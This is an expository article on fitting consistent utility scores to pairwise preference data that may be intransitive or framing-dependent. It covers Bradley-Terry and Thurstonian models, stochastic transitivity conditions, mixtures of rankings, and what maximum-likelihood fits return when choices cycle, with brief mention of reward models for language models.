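# Fitting Consistent Utilities to Intransitive or Framing-Dependent Preference Data

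## Comparisons, rankings and utilities

Fitting utilities to preference data means giving each option a number, so that differences between the numbers account for the choices someone made between pairs of options. The data are pairwise comparisons, each recording two options and which one the chooser picked. Psychologists scaled handwriting samples this way in the 1920s. Food scientists later did the same with recipes and chess federations with players, and AI developers now do it with chatbot answers. People usually find it easier to pick the better of two essays than to give either one a mark, so much of what is known about preferences comes from pairwise comparisons. Giving each option one number assumes a consistent ranking, but real choices can run in a circle or change with the wording of the question, and the usual methods return numbers even in those cases.

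Suppose a canteen serves two of three dishes (curry, pie and salad) each day, and one customer eats there for ninety days, facing each pair thirty times. She chooses curry over pie on 20 of 30 days, pie over salad on 20, and curry over salad on 24. The choice probability of one option over another is how often a person picks it when offered the same pair repeatedly, so we can estimate hers as roughly 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5.

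### When numbers can stand for a ranking

Decision theory begins with the relation "at least as good as", which is simpler than frequencies. Completeness means that, for any two dishes, the customer finds one at least as good as the other. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she finds curry at least as good as pie, and pie at least as good as salad, she finds curry at least as good as salad. For a finite set of options, numbers can represent her preferences exactly when both conditions hold. This theorem appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Each dish's number can be the count of dishes, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If she ranks curry first, pie second and salad third, the numbers are 3, 2 and 1.

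The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would do just as well, because only the order matters. Utilities of this kind are ordinal, so their averages are not meaningful. For example, if one pair of prospects has utilities 2 and 4 and another has utilities 0 and 5, then at even chances the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 doesn't change the order of the four prospects, but the second pair now has the higher average, 5.

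Either condition can fail. A person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). A forced choice, a question that allows only "A" or "B", hides this because she has to pick one, and the record then looks complete. It also hides indifference. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) describes a shopper who doesn't care whether a screwdriver has a red or a blue handle and sometimes takes one, sometimes the other. An analyst who rules out indifference has to call that shopper irrational, but allowing it without limit would let the analyst explain any choices by supposing that the shopper is indifferent between all the options.

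Transitivity fails when choices form a cycle, so that the chooser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more often than not. The canteen customer might compare curry with pie on flavour, pie with salad on how filling they are, and salad with curry on price. No three numbers can represent that cycle, since the number for curry would have to be larger than itself. People disagree about whether she is making a mistake. The classic argument that she is making one is the money pump. If she will pay a little for each dish she prefers, a trader can lead her from curry to salad, from salad to pie and from pie back to curry, and she loses money each time round. The argument assumes that she will go on paying however much she has already lost, which not everyone accepts. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity on other grounds, arguing that if the alternative on offer changes how she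 sees a dish, the description of the dish should mention that alternative. This preserves transitivity, but it makes salad-instead-of-curry and salad-instead-of-pie separate options, so "the utility of salad" no longer refers to one thing.

A frame is any feature of how someone asks a question (order, wording, labels, answer format) that leaves the options unchanged. Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that a taster may prefer a sample simply because it came first. If a customer chooses curry over another dish more often when the menu lists curry first, that pair of dishes has two choice probabilities, and neither is obviously the real one.

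### What frequencies add

The customer chose curry over salad more reliably than she chose curry over pie, which suggests that the gap in utility is wider between curry and salad than between curry and pie. A ranking alone gives the order of the dishes but not the size of these gaps. Economists usually measure the gaps with gambles, using a method that Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. If she is indifferent between getting pie for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of curry and a 1/4 chance of salad, then the utility of pie is three quarters of the way from salad to curry. Economists can also estimate the gaps from how often she chooses each dish over another, without using gambles.

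Choice frequencies can show how strongly someone prefers one option to another only because people waver. A customer who never wavered would take curry 30 times out of 30 whether she liked it slightly or vastly better, so her choices would show only which dish she preferred. To infer a difference in utility from a frequency, an analyst needs a model of this wavering, or noise.

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supplied one. Each look at an item, he supposed, produces an impression that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. He took the impressions to follow a normal curve. In the Thurstonian model, then, the utility of A is a draw from a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation σ, the utility of B is a draw from another with mean b and standard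 deviation τ, and the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent,

P(A over B) = Φ((a − b) / √(σ² + τ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The means a and b are the scores, or fitted utilities.

If the customer's opinion of the curry varies a lot from day to day, its standard deviation is large, and the curry's score has to be further ahead for it to win two times in three. Thurstone's full law gave each item its own standard deviation and let the two impressions in a comparison be correlated. Even with one common correlation, three dishes would leave five unknowns and only three frequencies to estimate them from. Thurstone reckoned that the problem becomes solvable at five items. His simplest version, Case V, assumes that all the standard deviations are equal. Setting them to 1 reduces the formula to Φ((a − b)/√2), the form most later users adopted.

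The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic function:

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equivalently, the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between the two scores. The arithmetic is easiest with "worths", the quantities e^a and e^b. If curry has a worth of 4, pie 2 and salad 1, then curry beats pie with probability 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3, pie beats salad with probability 2/3, and curry beats salad with probability 4/5. These probabilities match the customer's record exactly. The scores are the logarithms of the worths, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, and adding the same constant to all three would not change any prediction. Pie is halfway between salad and curry on this scale, but three quarters of the way up on the scale from the gamble. The two can differ without contradiction because the first scale measures how reliably she tells the dishes apart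 and the second measures what risks she would take for them.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that Thurstone's account also leads to the Bradley-Terry formula if the noise has a different shape. An impression that is the average of many small stimuli tends towards a normal distribution, but one that is the largest of them tends towards one of the extreme-value distributions, and Bradley-Terry follows. Both models are random-utility models, in which choices come from a probability distribution over utility assignments, and so over consistent rankings. The customer in such a model has a consistent ranking on any single day, but it may differ from the previous day's. Bradley-Terry and the equal-variance Thurstonian model are also fixed-score models, in which each option has one score and the noise is independent and identically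 distributed.

In practice the two models are hard to tell apart. From the customer's first two frequencies, the equal-variance Thurstonian model predicts that she will take curry over salad 80.5% of the time, against 80% under Bradley-Terry. The models differ more when one option is almost always chosen. A choice that someone makes 99 times in 100 implies a gap between scores 6.6 times as wide as a two-in-three choice under Bradley-Terry, and 5.4 times as wide under the Thurstonian model. More pairwise data cannot always settle which noise distribution is right. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that several noise distributions produce exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs, and that only choices among three options single one out. The normal distribution is the important exception, since no other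 noise distribution fully reproduces its pairwise predictions. The distances between scores therefore depend partly on the data and partly on the analyst's assumption about the noise.

The logistic formula has had several inventors. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929 to rate chess players who had not all played each other equally often, and applied it to the 1924 New York tournament. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* dates the paper to 1928 and reports that the leading researchers of the 1950s did not cite it and may not have known of it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model in 1952 while working on taste tests. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If the canteen offered all three dishes at once, Luce's axiom implies that the customer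 would choose curry 4 times in 7, pie 2 times and salad once.

### How the fit works

Analysts usually find the scores by maximum likelihood. Pick some trial scores, work out the probability that they give to the choices the customer in fact made, and adjust them until that probability is as high as it can go. For each pair the contribution is p^wins × (1 − p)^losses, and the likelihood is the product over all pairs. The recipe is the same for both models, with the logistic or the normal formula supplying p. (Thurstone himself worked pair by pair, converting each proportion into a distance on the normal curve.)

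The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Zermelo's method for finding them, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered, starts with equal worths. It then calculates each option's new worth by dividing its wins by the sum, over all its comparisons, of 1/(its own worth + its opponent's worth), and repeats. Curry won 44 times, pie 30 and salad 16. The first pass gives worths of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, the second gives 0.53, 0.31 and 0.15, and they settle at 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1.

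The Bradley-Terry model can estimate choice probabilities for pairs that were never compared. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, fitted it to 372 judgments on four versions of a food product, two of which the tasters had never compared with each other. The fitted worths of those two, 0.229 and 0.143, imply that the first would win about 62% of the time. The model can do this because it doesn't give each pair its own probability. It describes the 4,950 pairs among a hundred options, for example, with 99 free numbers. Bradley compared its fit with that of a model that does give every pair its own probability, and found no reason to doubt the simpler model for these data. In his experience, it usually suited food data. Where it did not, one product often had some characteristic that the others lacked.

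Pooling several people's choices is riskier. In Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times. The diets won 1, 7 and 7 comparisons with the first taster, and 7, 5 and 3 with the second. A test on the pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 shows no reliable difference between the diets, although the first taster's least favourite was the second's favourite. Thurstone had earlier thought it safe to treat a group like a single observer "if the group is not split in some curious way".

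Butler and Whelan cite a 1957 result by Lester Ford that finite scores for every option exist only if the options cannot be split into two groups where one group won every comparison against the other. Perfectly consistent choices fail this condition. If a customer always chose curry over anything else, for example, the fitted score for curry would grow without limit. Analysts avoid this by assuming in advance that extreme scores are unlikely. A customer whose choices always went in a circle would not cause this problem.

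This matters for two current uses of preference data. Developers of language models collect human judgments on pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores each response and then guides the training of the language model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call Bradley-Terry the predominant approach to learning from such comparisons and point out that standard practice assumes the data follow it. Other researchers ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and interpret the fitted scores as the models' own preferences.

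Suppose, finally, that the canteen customer's choices had formed a cycle, with curry chosen over pie, pie over salad and salad over curry on 20 days out of 30 each. Every dish would have 30 wins and 30 losses, so maximum likelihood would return three equal scores, as it would for someone who tossed a coin every day. The fit nearly always returns scores, so what do they mean when no consistent ranking lies behind the data?

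## Which patterns of choice each model allows

Bradley-Terry scores reproduced the canteen customer's record exactly, but only because her three frequencies happened to be a combination the model permits. If she had chosen curry over salad on 20 days out of 30 instead of 24, no three scores would have matched all three frequencies. Every model permits only some combinations of frequencies, and if the data fall outside them, its scores will mispredict at least one pair.

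The easiest way to compare the models is to take three options, suppose that A usually beats B and B usually beats C, and ask how often A must then beat C. ("Beats" means only that the chooser picks one over the other.)

### The cycle sum under Bradley-Terry

Under Bradley-Terry the log odds for each pair equal the difference between two scores. Add them up on the way round from A to B, B to C and C back to A:

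(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0.

Each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, however long. Undoing the logarithms turns the sum into a product: the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If p, q and r are the probabilities of A over B, B over C and A over C, then

r / (1 − r) = [p / (1 − p)] × [q / (1 − q)], and so r = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

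The customer's odds were 2 to 1 for curry over pie and 2 to 1 for pie over salad. Multiplying them gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5, for curry over salad. In *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023) derive the same formula for baseball teams and note that the answer does not depend on which third team links the two being compared.

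*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, explains that Luce put the condition another way in 1959. If someone answers the three questions independently, cycles in the two directions must be equally likely. For the customer, each has probability 4/45, so about 18% of her rounds of three answers would form a cycle even though Bradley-Terry describes her perfectly.

The converse also holds if no probability is 0 or 1. When the log odds sum to zero around every set of three options, an analyst can score one option 0 and every other option by its log odds against that one, and these scores will reproduce the choice probabilities for every pair. This condition is hard to meet with many options. For a hundred options, the data must satisfy 4,851 separate equations, one for each pair beyond the 99 that fix the scores.

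Real data won't satisfy these equations exactly, and Spearing and colleagues measure the deviation in log odds. If the customer had chosen curry over salad only 20 times in 30, her log odds would have summed to 0.69 around the cycle instead of zero. Log odds suit this better than differences in probability, because equal changes in probability can be very different changes in odds. Moving from 0.5 to 0.599 changes the odds from even to about 1.5 to 1, while moving from 0.9 to 0.999 changes them from 9 to 1 to 999 to 1.

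### Strong, moderate and weak stochastic transitivity

The equal-variance Thurstonian model also fixes the third probability, using distances on the normal curve in place of log odds. An analyst who does not know the shape of the noise cannot calculate the third probability but can still put a floor under it. In a fixed-score model the noise is the same for every option, so the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap a − b. It is one half when the gap is zero, and it never falls as the gap widens. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the gap between a and c is wider than either of the other two, so A must beat C at least as reliably as either of those wins. This is the strongest of three conditions, all of which apply whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time:

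- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(A over C) is at least the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(A over C) is at least the smaller of the two.
- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(A over C) is at least 1/2.

If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the floors are 80%, 60% and 50%. (He and Natenzon use a slightly stricter moderate condition, under which A must beat C more often than the smaller figure unless all three are equal.)

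Every fixed-score model satisfies the strong condition, but some data satisfy it without fitting any fixed-score model. Suppose that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60%, C beats D 60%, A beats C 75%, B beats D 80% and A beats D 90%. Every set of three options satisfies the condition. But A beats B more often than C beats D, so in a fixed-score model the gap a − b would have to be wider than c − d. Adding b − c to both gaps shows that a − c would also be wider than b − d. A would then beat C at least as often as B beats D, but the rates are 75% and 80%.

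A thought experiment by the statistician Leonard Savage shows why the strong condition is too strict. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony and picks each half the time. Offered the same bicycle with or without a bell, she always picks the one with the bell. Strong stochastic transitivity then implies that she always picks the bicycle with the bell over the pony. The moderate condition (in He and Natenzon's version) implies only that she picks it more than half the time. Later experiments confirm that people's choices often violate the strong condition but satisfy the moderate one.

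The Thurstonian model can accommodate the child once its standard deviations differ or its draws are correlated. Her impressions of the two bicycles rise and fall together, so the difference between them hardly varies and a bell is enough to decide it. Unequal standard deviations have a similar effect. Let A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1, with independent draws. Then

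P(A over B) = Φ(1/√9.01) ≈ 0.63,

P(B over C) = Φ(1/√0.02) ≈ 1.00,

P(A over C) = Φ(2/√9.01) ≈ 0.75.

The strong condition would require A to beat C almost every time, but A fluctuates so much that it wins only three times in four, even though its mean is 2 above C's. B almost always beats C with a gap of only 1, because B and C barely fluctuate. An analyst who treated these frequencies as gaps between fixed scores would place C further below B than below A, although A has the highest mean.

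The Thurstonian model always meets the moderate floor, whatever its means and variances, even with correlated draws. In He and Natenzon's proof, the probability of A over B rises with the ratio (a − b)/d(A,B), where d(A,B) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws. These standard deviations satisfy the triangle inequality, so d(A,C) is never more than d(A,B) + d(B,C). Let r be the ratio for A and C, and suppose that A beat C less often than A beat B and less often than B beat C. Then a − b would be more than r × d(A,B), and b − c would be more than r × d(B,C). Together, these would make a − c more than r × (d(A,B) + d(B,C)), and therefore more than r × d(A,C). But a − c equals r × d(A,C) by definition, so the supposition is impossible.

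He and Natenzon also prove the converse, that any probabilities satisfying their moderate condition can come from one score per option and a set of such distances. If the model lets some pairs be harder to compare than others without requiring the difficulties to behave like distances, the probabilities need to satisfy only the weak condition. Apart from ties, this condition holds exactly when the majority choices form a ranking. It allows A to beat C just 51% of the time even if A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time.

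### Mixtures of rankings

Random-utility models in general need not satisfy even the weak condition. Suppose the canteen customer wakes each day in one of three equally likely moods. In the first she ranks the dishes curry, pie, salad; in the second pie, salad, curry; and in the third salad, curry, pie. Then curry beats pie in two of the three moods, as pie does salad and salad does curry. These frequencies match the 20 days out of 30 for each pair recorded for the customer whose choices ran in a circle, so she could have had a consistent ranking every day.

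The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in 1785 for voting, where each voter's preferences are consistent but the majority's form a cycle. In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, Regenwetter and colleagues (2010) conclude from this that researchers should stop treating violations of weak stochastic transitivity as evidence of intransitive preferences, since a person whose ranking varies can produce them too.

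Mixtures of rankings do have a limit. Take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". No ranking can make all three true, since A would have to stand above itself, and none can make all three false, since that would be a cycle in the other direction. Each ranking therefore makes either one or two of them true. Averaging over any distribution of rankings gives the triangle inequality:

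1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Condorcet's mixture reaches the upper limit, so 2/3 is the highest probability a random-utility model can produce in a cycle of three with equal probabilities. If the customer had chosen in the direction of the cycle on 25 days out of 30 for each pair, and her true probabilities matched those frequencies, no mixture of daily rankings could explain her choices. The probability can be higher in longer cycles. If all n rotations of a ranking of n options are equally likely, each option in the cycle beats the next with probability (n − 1)/n.

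With up to five options, a random-utility model allows any pairwise choice probabilities that satisfy the triangle inequality on every set of three. With six or more, the probabilities must also meet other conditions, as a simplified version of an example in He and Natenzon shows. Of six options, A always beats C and F, B always beats C and E, D always beats E and F, and every other pair splits evenly. Every set of three satisfies the triangle inequality. However, a ranking that fits the certain choices can make at most one of the statements "C over D", "E over A" and "F over B" true. If C is above D, then A and B are above C, and E and F are below D, so the other two statements are false. If E is above A and F is above B, the ranking has to run E, A, F, B and back to E, which is impossible. The probabilities of the three statements therefore cannot add up to more than 1, but here each is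 0.5, so they add up to 1.5.

The full list of conditions grows quickly with the number of options. Regenwetter and colleagues report 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. When there are many options, researchers use a computer to check whether some mixture of rankings fits the data.

Authors use "random utility" in different senses. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use it only for fixed-score models, and so write that all random-utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. When they reject "random utility" for language models, in tests covered in a later section, they reject a single set of scores. The mixture of several orderings they propose instead is itself a random-utility model in the wider sense. Regenwetter and colleagues note that the narrow usage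 is the common one in econometrics and call it a bit odd, since it treats the noise as random and the utilities as fixed.

### Independent utilities that cycle

In Condorcet's mixture the utilities are linked, because on any day the customer ranks salad first, she also ranks pie last. Cycles can also occur when the utilities are independent. *Intransitive Dice* (Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues, 2013) traces this discovery to a short 1959 note by Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła, who showed that three independent random quantities can form a cycle in which each beats the next more than half the time. Martin Gardner made the paradox famous in 1970 with sets of dice.

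*On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) gives an example with three-sided dice. Die A has the faces 1, 5 and 9, die B has 2, 6 and 7, and die C has 3, 4 and 8, so each die averages 5. B beats A in five of the nine equally likely pairs of faces, C beats B in five, and A beats C in five.

Stronger cycles can arise when the quality of each dish varies independently from day to day. Suppose the pie always rates 2, the curry rates 1 on 61.8% of days and 4 on the rest, and the salad rates 3 on 61.8% of days and 0 on the rest. The pie beats the curry on 61.8% of days, and the salad beats the pie equally often. The curry beats the salad whenever the curry rates 4 (38.2% of days) and also when the curry rates 1 and the salad rates 0 (another 23.6%), for a total of 61.8%. The curry has the highest average rating and the salad the lowest, even though the salad usually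 beats the pie and the pie usually beats the curry.

Suppose three options form a cycle in which each is chosen over the next with probability x, y or z, where x ≤ y ≤ z. Trybuła showed that independent utilities can produce these probabilities if and only if x + yz ≤ 1 and (1 − z) + (1 − x)(1 − y) ≤ 1. When all three probabilities are equal, the first inequality becomes x + x² ≤ 1, which gives a maximum of (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Independent utilities therefore cannot make all three probabilities higher than this. The corresponding limit is 2/3 for four options, and for longer cycles it approaches but never reaches 3/4. For general mixtures of rankings, the limit is 2/3 with three options and 3/4 with four, and it approaches 1 as the cycle lengthens.

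Fixed-score models avoid the paradox because their noise is independent and identically distributed. Makhijani and Ugander stress in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) that the argument needs both properties. The Thurstonian model avoids the paradox even when the variances differ. A normal curve is symmetric, so the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the spread, and the options can be ranked by their means. This reasoning does not apply to the curry and the salad, because their distributions are lopsided.

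### Where the conditions cross

Condorcet's mixture satisfies the triangle inequality but fails weak stochastic transitivity, and other choice frequencies do the reverse. Suppose that A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. The majority choices rank A first, B second and C third, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. But the sum round the cycle is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.40 = 2.30, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2. Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. In a mixture of rankings that produces the first two frequencies, A is below B 5% of the time and B is below C 5% of the time, so A must beat C at least 90% of the time. A chooser who found A and C especially hard to compare could produce all three frequencies, but one who followed a consistent ranking on every occasion could not.

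The table gives the permitted values of P(A over C) for two starting points.

| Model or condition | P(A over B) = 0.60, P(B over C) = 0.80 | P(A over B) = P(B over C) = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | exactly 0.857 | exactly 0.997 |
| Thurstonian, equal variances | exactly 0.863 | exactly 0.9995 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.80 | at least 0.95 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 0.60 | at least 0.95 |
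| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.50 | at least 0.50 |
| Independent utilities, any distributions | at least 0.48 | at least 0.9025 |
| Triangle inequality | at least 0.40 | at least 0.90 |

Weak stochastic transitivity is stricter than the triangle inequality in the left-hand column and much looser in the right-hand one. Regenwetter and colleagues report that the weak condition permits three quarters of all possible triples of probabilities and the triangle inequality two thirds. With five options, the triangle inequality permits only 5% of the possible combinations. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows that even the strong condition guarantees a fit by some mixture of rankings only for up to six options, not for seven or more.

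Data pooled from many people can often be explained in more than one way. In a snack experiment that Si uses as an example, people picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. The strong condition would require them to pick KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time. The figure may be lower because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But the same percentages would arise if each person always followed one fixed ranking, with 58% ranking the snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 23% fruit, KitKat, M&M's; 16% fruit, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% KitKat, fruit, M&M's.

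Inconsistent people can also satisfy all these conditions. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) point this out for the weak condition and the triangle inequality in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. If half of a group always chose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other half always chose the reverse, every option would win half its comparisons against every other. Bradley-Terry would fit these frequencies perfectly, although nobody's choices followed a ranking. To detect this, an experimenter has to look at each person's answers to all three questions together, and repeat the questions to tell a stable cycle from a mistake.

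## What the fit returns when choices cycle

An analyst who fits a Bradley-Terry model to choices it cannot reproduce still gets one score per option. As the data grow, the scores converge to the values whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities, with the most weight on the pairs compared most often.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

For each pair of options, let p be the true choice probability of the first over the second, q the probability that the model gives, and w the pair's share of all comparisons. After many comparisons, the average log-likelihood of a choice is close to

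Σ w [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)],

where the sum runs over all pairs. This would be highest if q equalled p for every pair. When no scores achieve that, the model falls short of the maximum by

Σ w [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probability and the model's. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The maximum does not depend on the scores, so the scores that maximize the likelihood also minimize the weighted divergence. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for Bradley-Terry. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) had established the general result that maximum likelihood converges to a definite limit even when the model is wrong.

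Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each, and faces the three pairs equally often. Each option wins 90% of the time against one of the others and 10% against the other, so the fit gives all three equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. The divergence is 0.53 bits per comparison. If the rate were two in three, it would be 0.08 bits. Someone who was indifferent between the options and chose at random would get the same equal scores with zero divergence.

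The likelihood doesn't distinguish these two people either. A model that gives every answer a probability of one half has an average log-likelihood of −1 bit for both of them. To see the difference, the analyst has to fit a second model that gives each pair its own probability. This raises the average to −0.47 bits for the person who cycles but doesn't improve it for the coin-tosser.

White also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid when the model is wrong. If the person who cycles answers a fixed number of questions about each pair, the usual formula overstates the standard errors of the scores by two-thirds, because it assumes that her answers vary as much as coin tosses when nine in ten of her answers about each pair are the same.

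### Why only the total wins matter

Finding the best scores means asking how the log-likelihood changes as one score moves. Suppose A and B met n times, A won a share p of those comparisons, and the model predicts q. The slope of the logistic function is q(1 − q), so raising A's score changes the log-likelihood of these comparisons at the rate

n [p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q] = n(p − q).

At the best scores, these rates cancel out over all of A's opponents. The same holds for every other option, which gives the score equation:

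Σ n p = Σ n q.

The left-hand side is the number of comparisons the option won, and the right-hand side is the number the model expects it to win. Two records give the same scores if they have the same number of comparisons for each pair and the same total wins for each option, even if the wins are spread differently over opponents.

The canteen customer faced each pair of dishes thirty times, and her worths came out at 4 for curry, 2 for pie and 1 for salad. Two other customers would get exactly the same worths:

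| | Curry over pie | Pie over salad | Curry over salad | Total wins (curry, pie, salad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original customer | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 44, 30, 16 |
| Second customer | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 44, 30, 16 |
| Third customer | 14 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 44, 30, 16 |

Bradley-Terry fits the first customer's frequencies exactly. The second customer's frequencies break the triangle inequality, so no mixture of rankings could produce them if they were her true probabilities. The third customer usually picks pie over curry, salad over pie and curry over salad, so her majority choices form a cycle. Yet the model predicts that all three customers will choose curry over pie two times in three.

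Pukdee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 16 items whose choice probabilities followed Bradley-Terry exactly, with true scores between −1 and 1. They made a second version by shifting wins around cycles of three items, which left each item's total wins unchanged. A small neural network trained on either version converged towards the same scores. With 131,072 comparisons, its typical error in the scores was 0.10 for the original version and 0.07 for the one with cycles, but its predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 and 6.6 percentage points respectively. More data brought the scores closer to their target in both versions but could not remove the prediction error caused by the cycles.

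### Ranking by Borda score

An option's Borda score is its average probability of being chosen over the other options. When every pair comes up equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the options in order of their Borda scores, whether or not the model is right.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the fitted scores and σ for the logistic function, and define

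f(t) = σ(t − s₁) + σ(t − s₂) + … ,

with one term for each option. Count each option as also winning half a comparison against itself. By the score equation, an option with score s has an observed total of f(s) wins, when each pair counts as one comparison. The function f is the same for every option and always increases with t, so the option with more wins must have the higher score. The score equation goes back to Zermelo, but Halpern and colleagues note that he and several later authors assumed that Bradley-Terry had generated the data. The ranking result does not need that assumption.

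The agreement between the Bradley-Terry ranking and Borda scores depends on the logistic function. Unlike Bradley-Terry, the Thurstonian fit weights the differences between observed and fitted frequencies, with larger weights for lopsided pairs. Suppose A usually beats B, both usually beat C, and A and B have equal Borda scores. Then B must beat C more reliably than A does. Bradley-Terry ties A and B, but the Thurstonian fit puts B ahead.

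An option's Borda score depends on which other options it is compared with. Suppose diners choose curry over pie 60% of the time, curry over salad 60% and pie over salad 75%. Curry has a Borda score of 0.60 and pie 0.575, so curry gets the higher fitted score. Now the canteen adds a second salad, almost identical to the first, and diners choose between the two salads at random. Curry still averages 0.60, but pie rises to 0.63 and now ranks first, even though diners still prefer curry to pie 60% of the time. If the diners' choices had followed a Bradley-Terry model, the extra salad would not have changed the order. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are common when the options are texts from a language model, which may word the same answer in many ways.

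The ranking result can also fail when some pairs come up more often than others, as *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes. Take the 90% cycle again, but ask about A and B ten times as often as about the other two pairs. C meets A and B equally often, beating A 90% of the time and B 10%, so its fitted probabilities against the two must add up to 1. That puts its score halfway between theirs. The score equation for A is then

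10σ(a − b) + σ((a − b)/2) = 10 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 9.1,

and the solution is a − b ≈ 1.66. The fit ranks the options A, C, B, although every Borda score is still 0.5. It predicts that A will beat C 70% of the time and that C will beat B 70% of the time, when the true figure is 10% in both cases.

This ranking comes entirely from the choice of questions. If B and C had come up ten times as often instead, the ranking would have been B, A, C, and with C and A it would have been C, B, A. The average divergence also falls from 0.53 to 0.21 bits per comparison, because most of the questions are now about the one pair that the model predicts fairly well. An analyst who looked only at the overall fit would therefore think that Bradley-Terry suited this person better than before, although the person's preferences are just as cyclic.

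### Splitting the log odds

When the log odds do not sum to zero around every cycle, an analyst can still split them into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic component that they cannot. For three options, the analyst adds up the log odds around the cycle and subtracts a third of the sum from each pair's log odds.

If the canteen customer had chosen curry over salad on only 20 days out of 30, the log odds for each pair would be 0.69 in size, and their sum round the cycle would also be 0.69. The cyclic component is a third of that sum, or 0.23 for each pair in the direction of the cycle. Subtracting it leaves gaps of 0.46 between curry and pie, 0.46 between pie and salad, and 0.92 between curry and salad, which three scores can reproduce.

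With more options, the analyst finds the split by least squares, choosing scores that minimise

Σ w [ℓ − (a − b)]²,

where ℓ is the log odds of A over B and the sum again runs over all pairs. If every pair has the same weight, each option's score is simply its average log odds against all the options, counting zero against itself. The differences between these scores are the score part, and whatever remains is the cyclic component. The two parts are at right angles in the geometric sense, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole. The cyclic component accounts for a ninth of the total for this customer and for all of it in the 90% cycle.

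In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) brought the split from a branch of geometry to the study of rankings. They argue that a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability", and propose using the size of the leftover part as that certificate. They also divide the leftover part into curl and harmonic components. The curl component consists of cycles among three options that were all compared with each other. The harmonic component consists of longer cycles that cannot be broken down into such triangles, as when four options are compared only in a ring. If every pair has been compared, the harmonic component is zero.

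The division can show how reliable a ranking is. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, gourmets may not agree on how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer any of the last three to any of the first three. The cycles are then mostly local, so the ranking is reliable for options that are far apart in it but not for neighbours.

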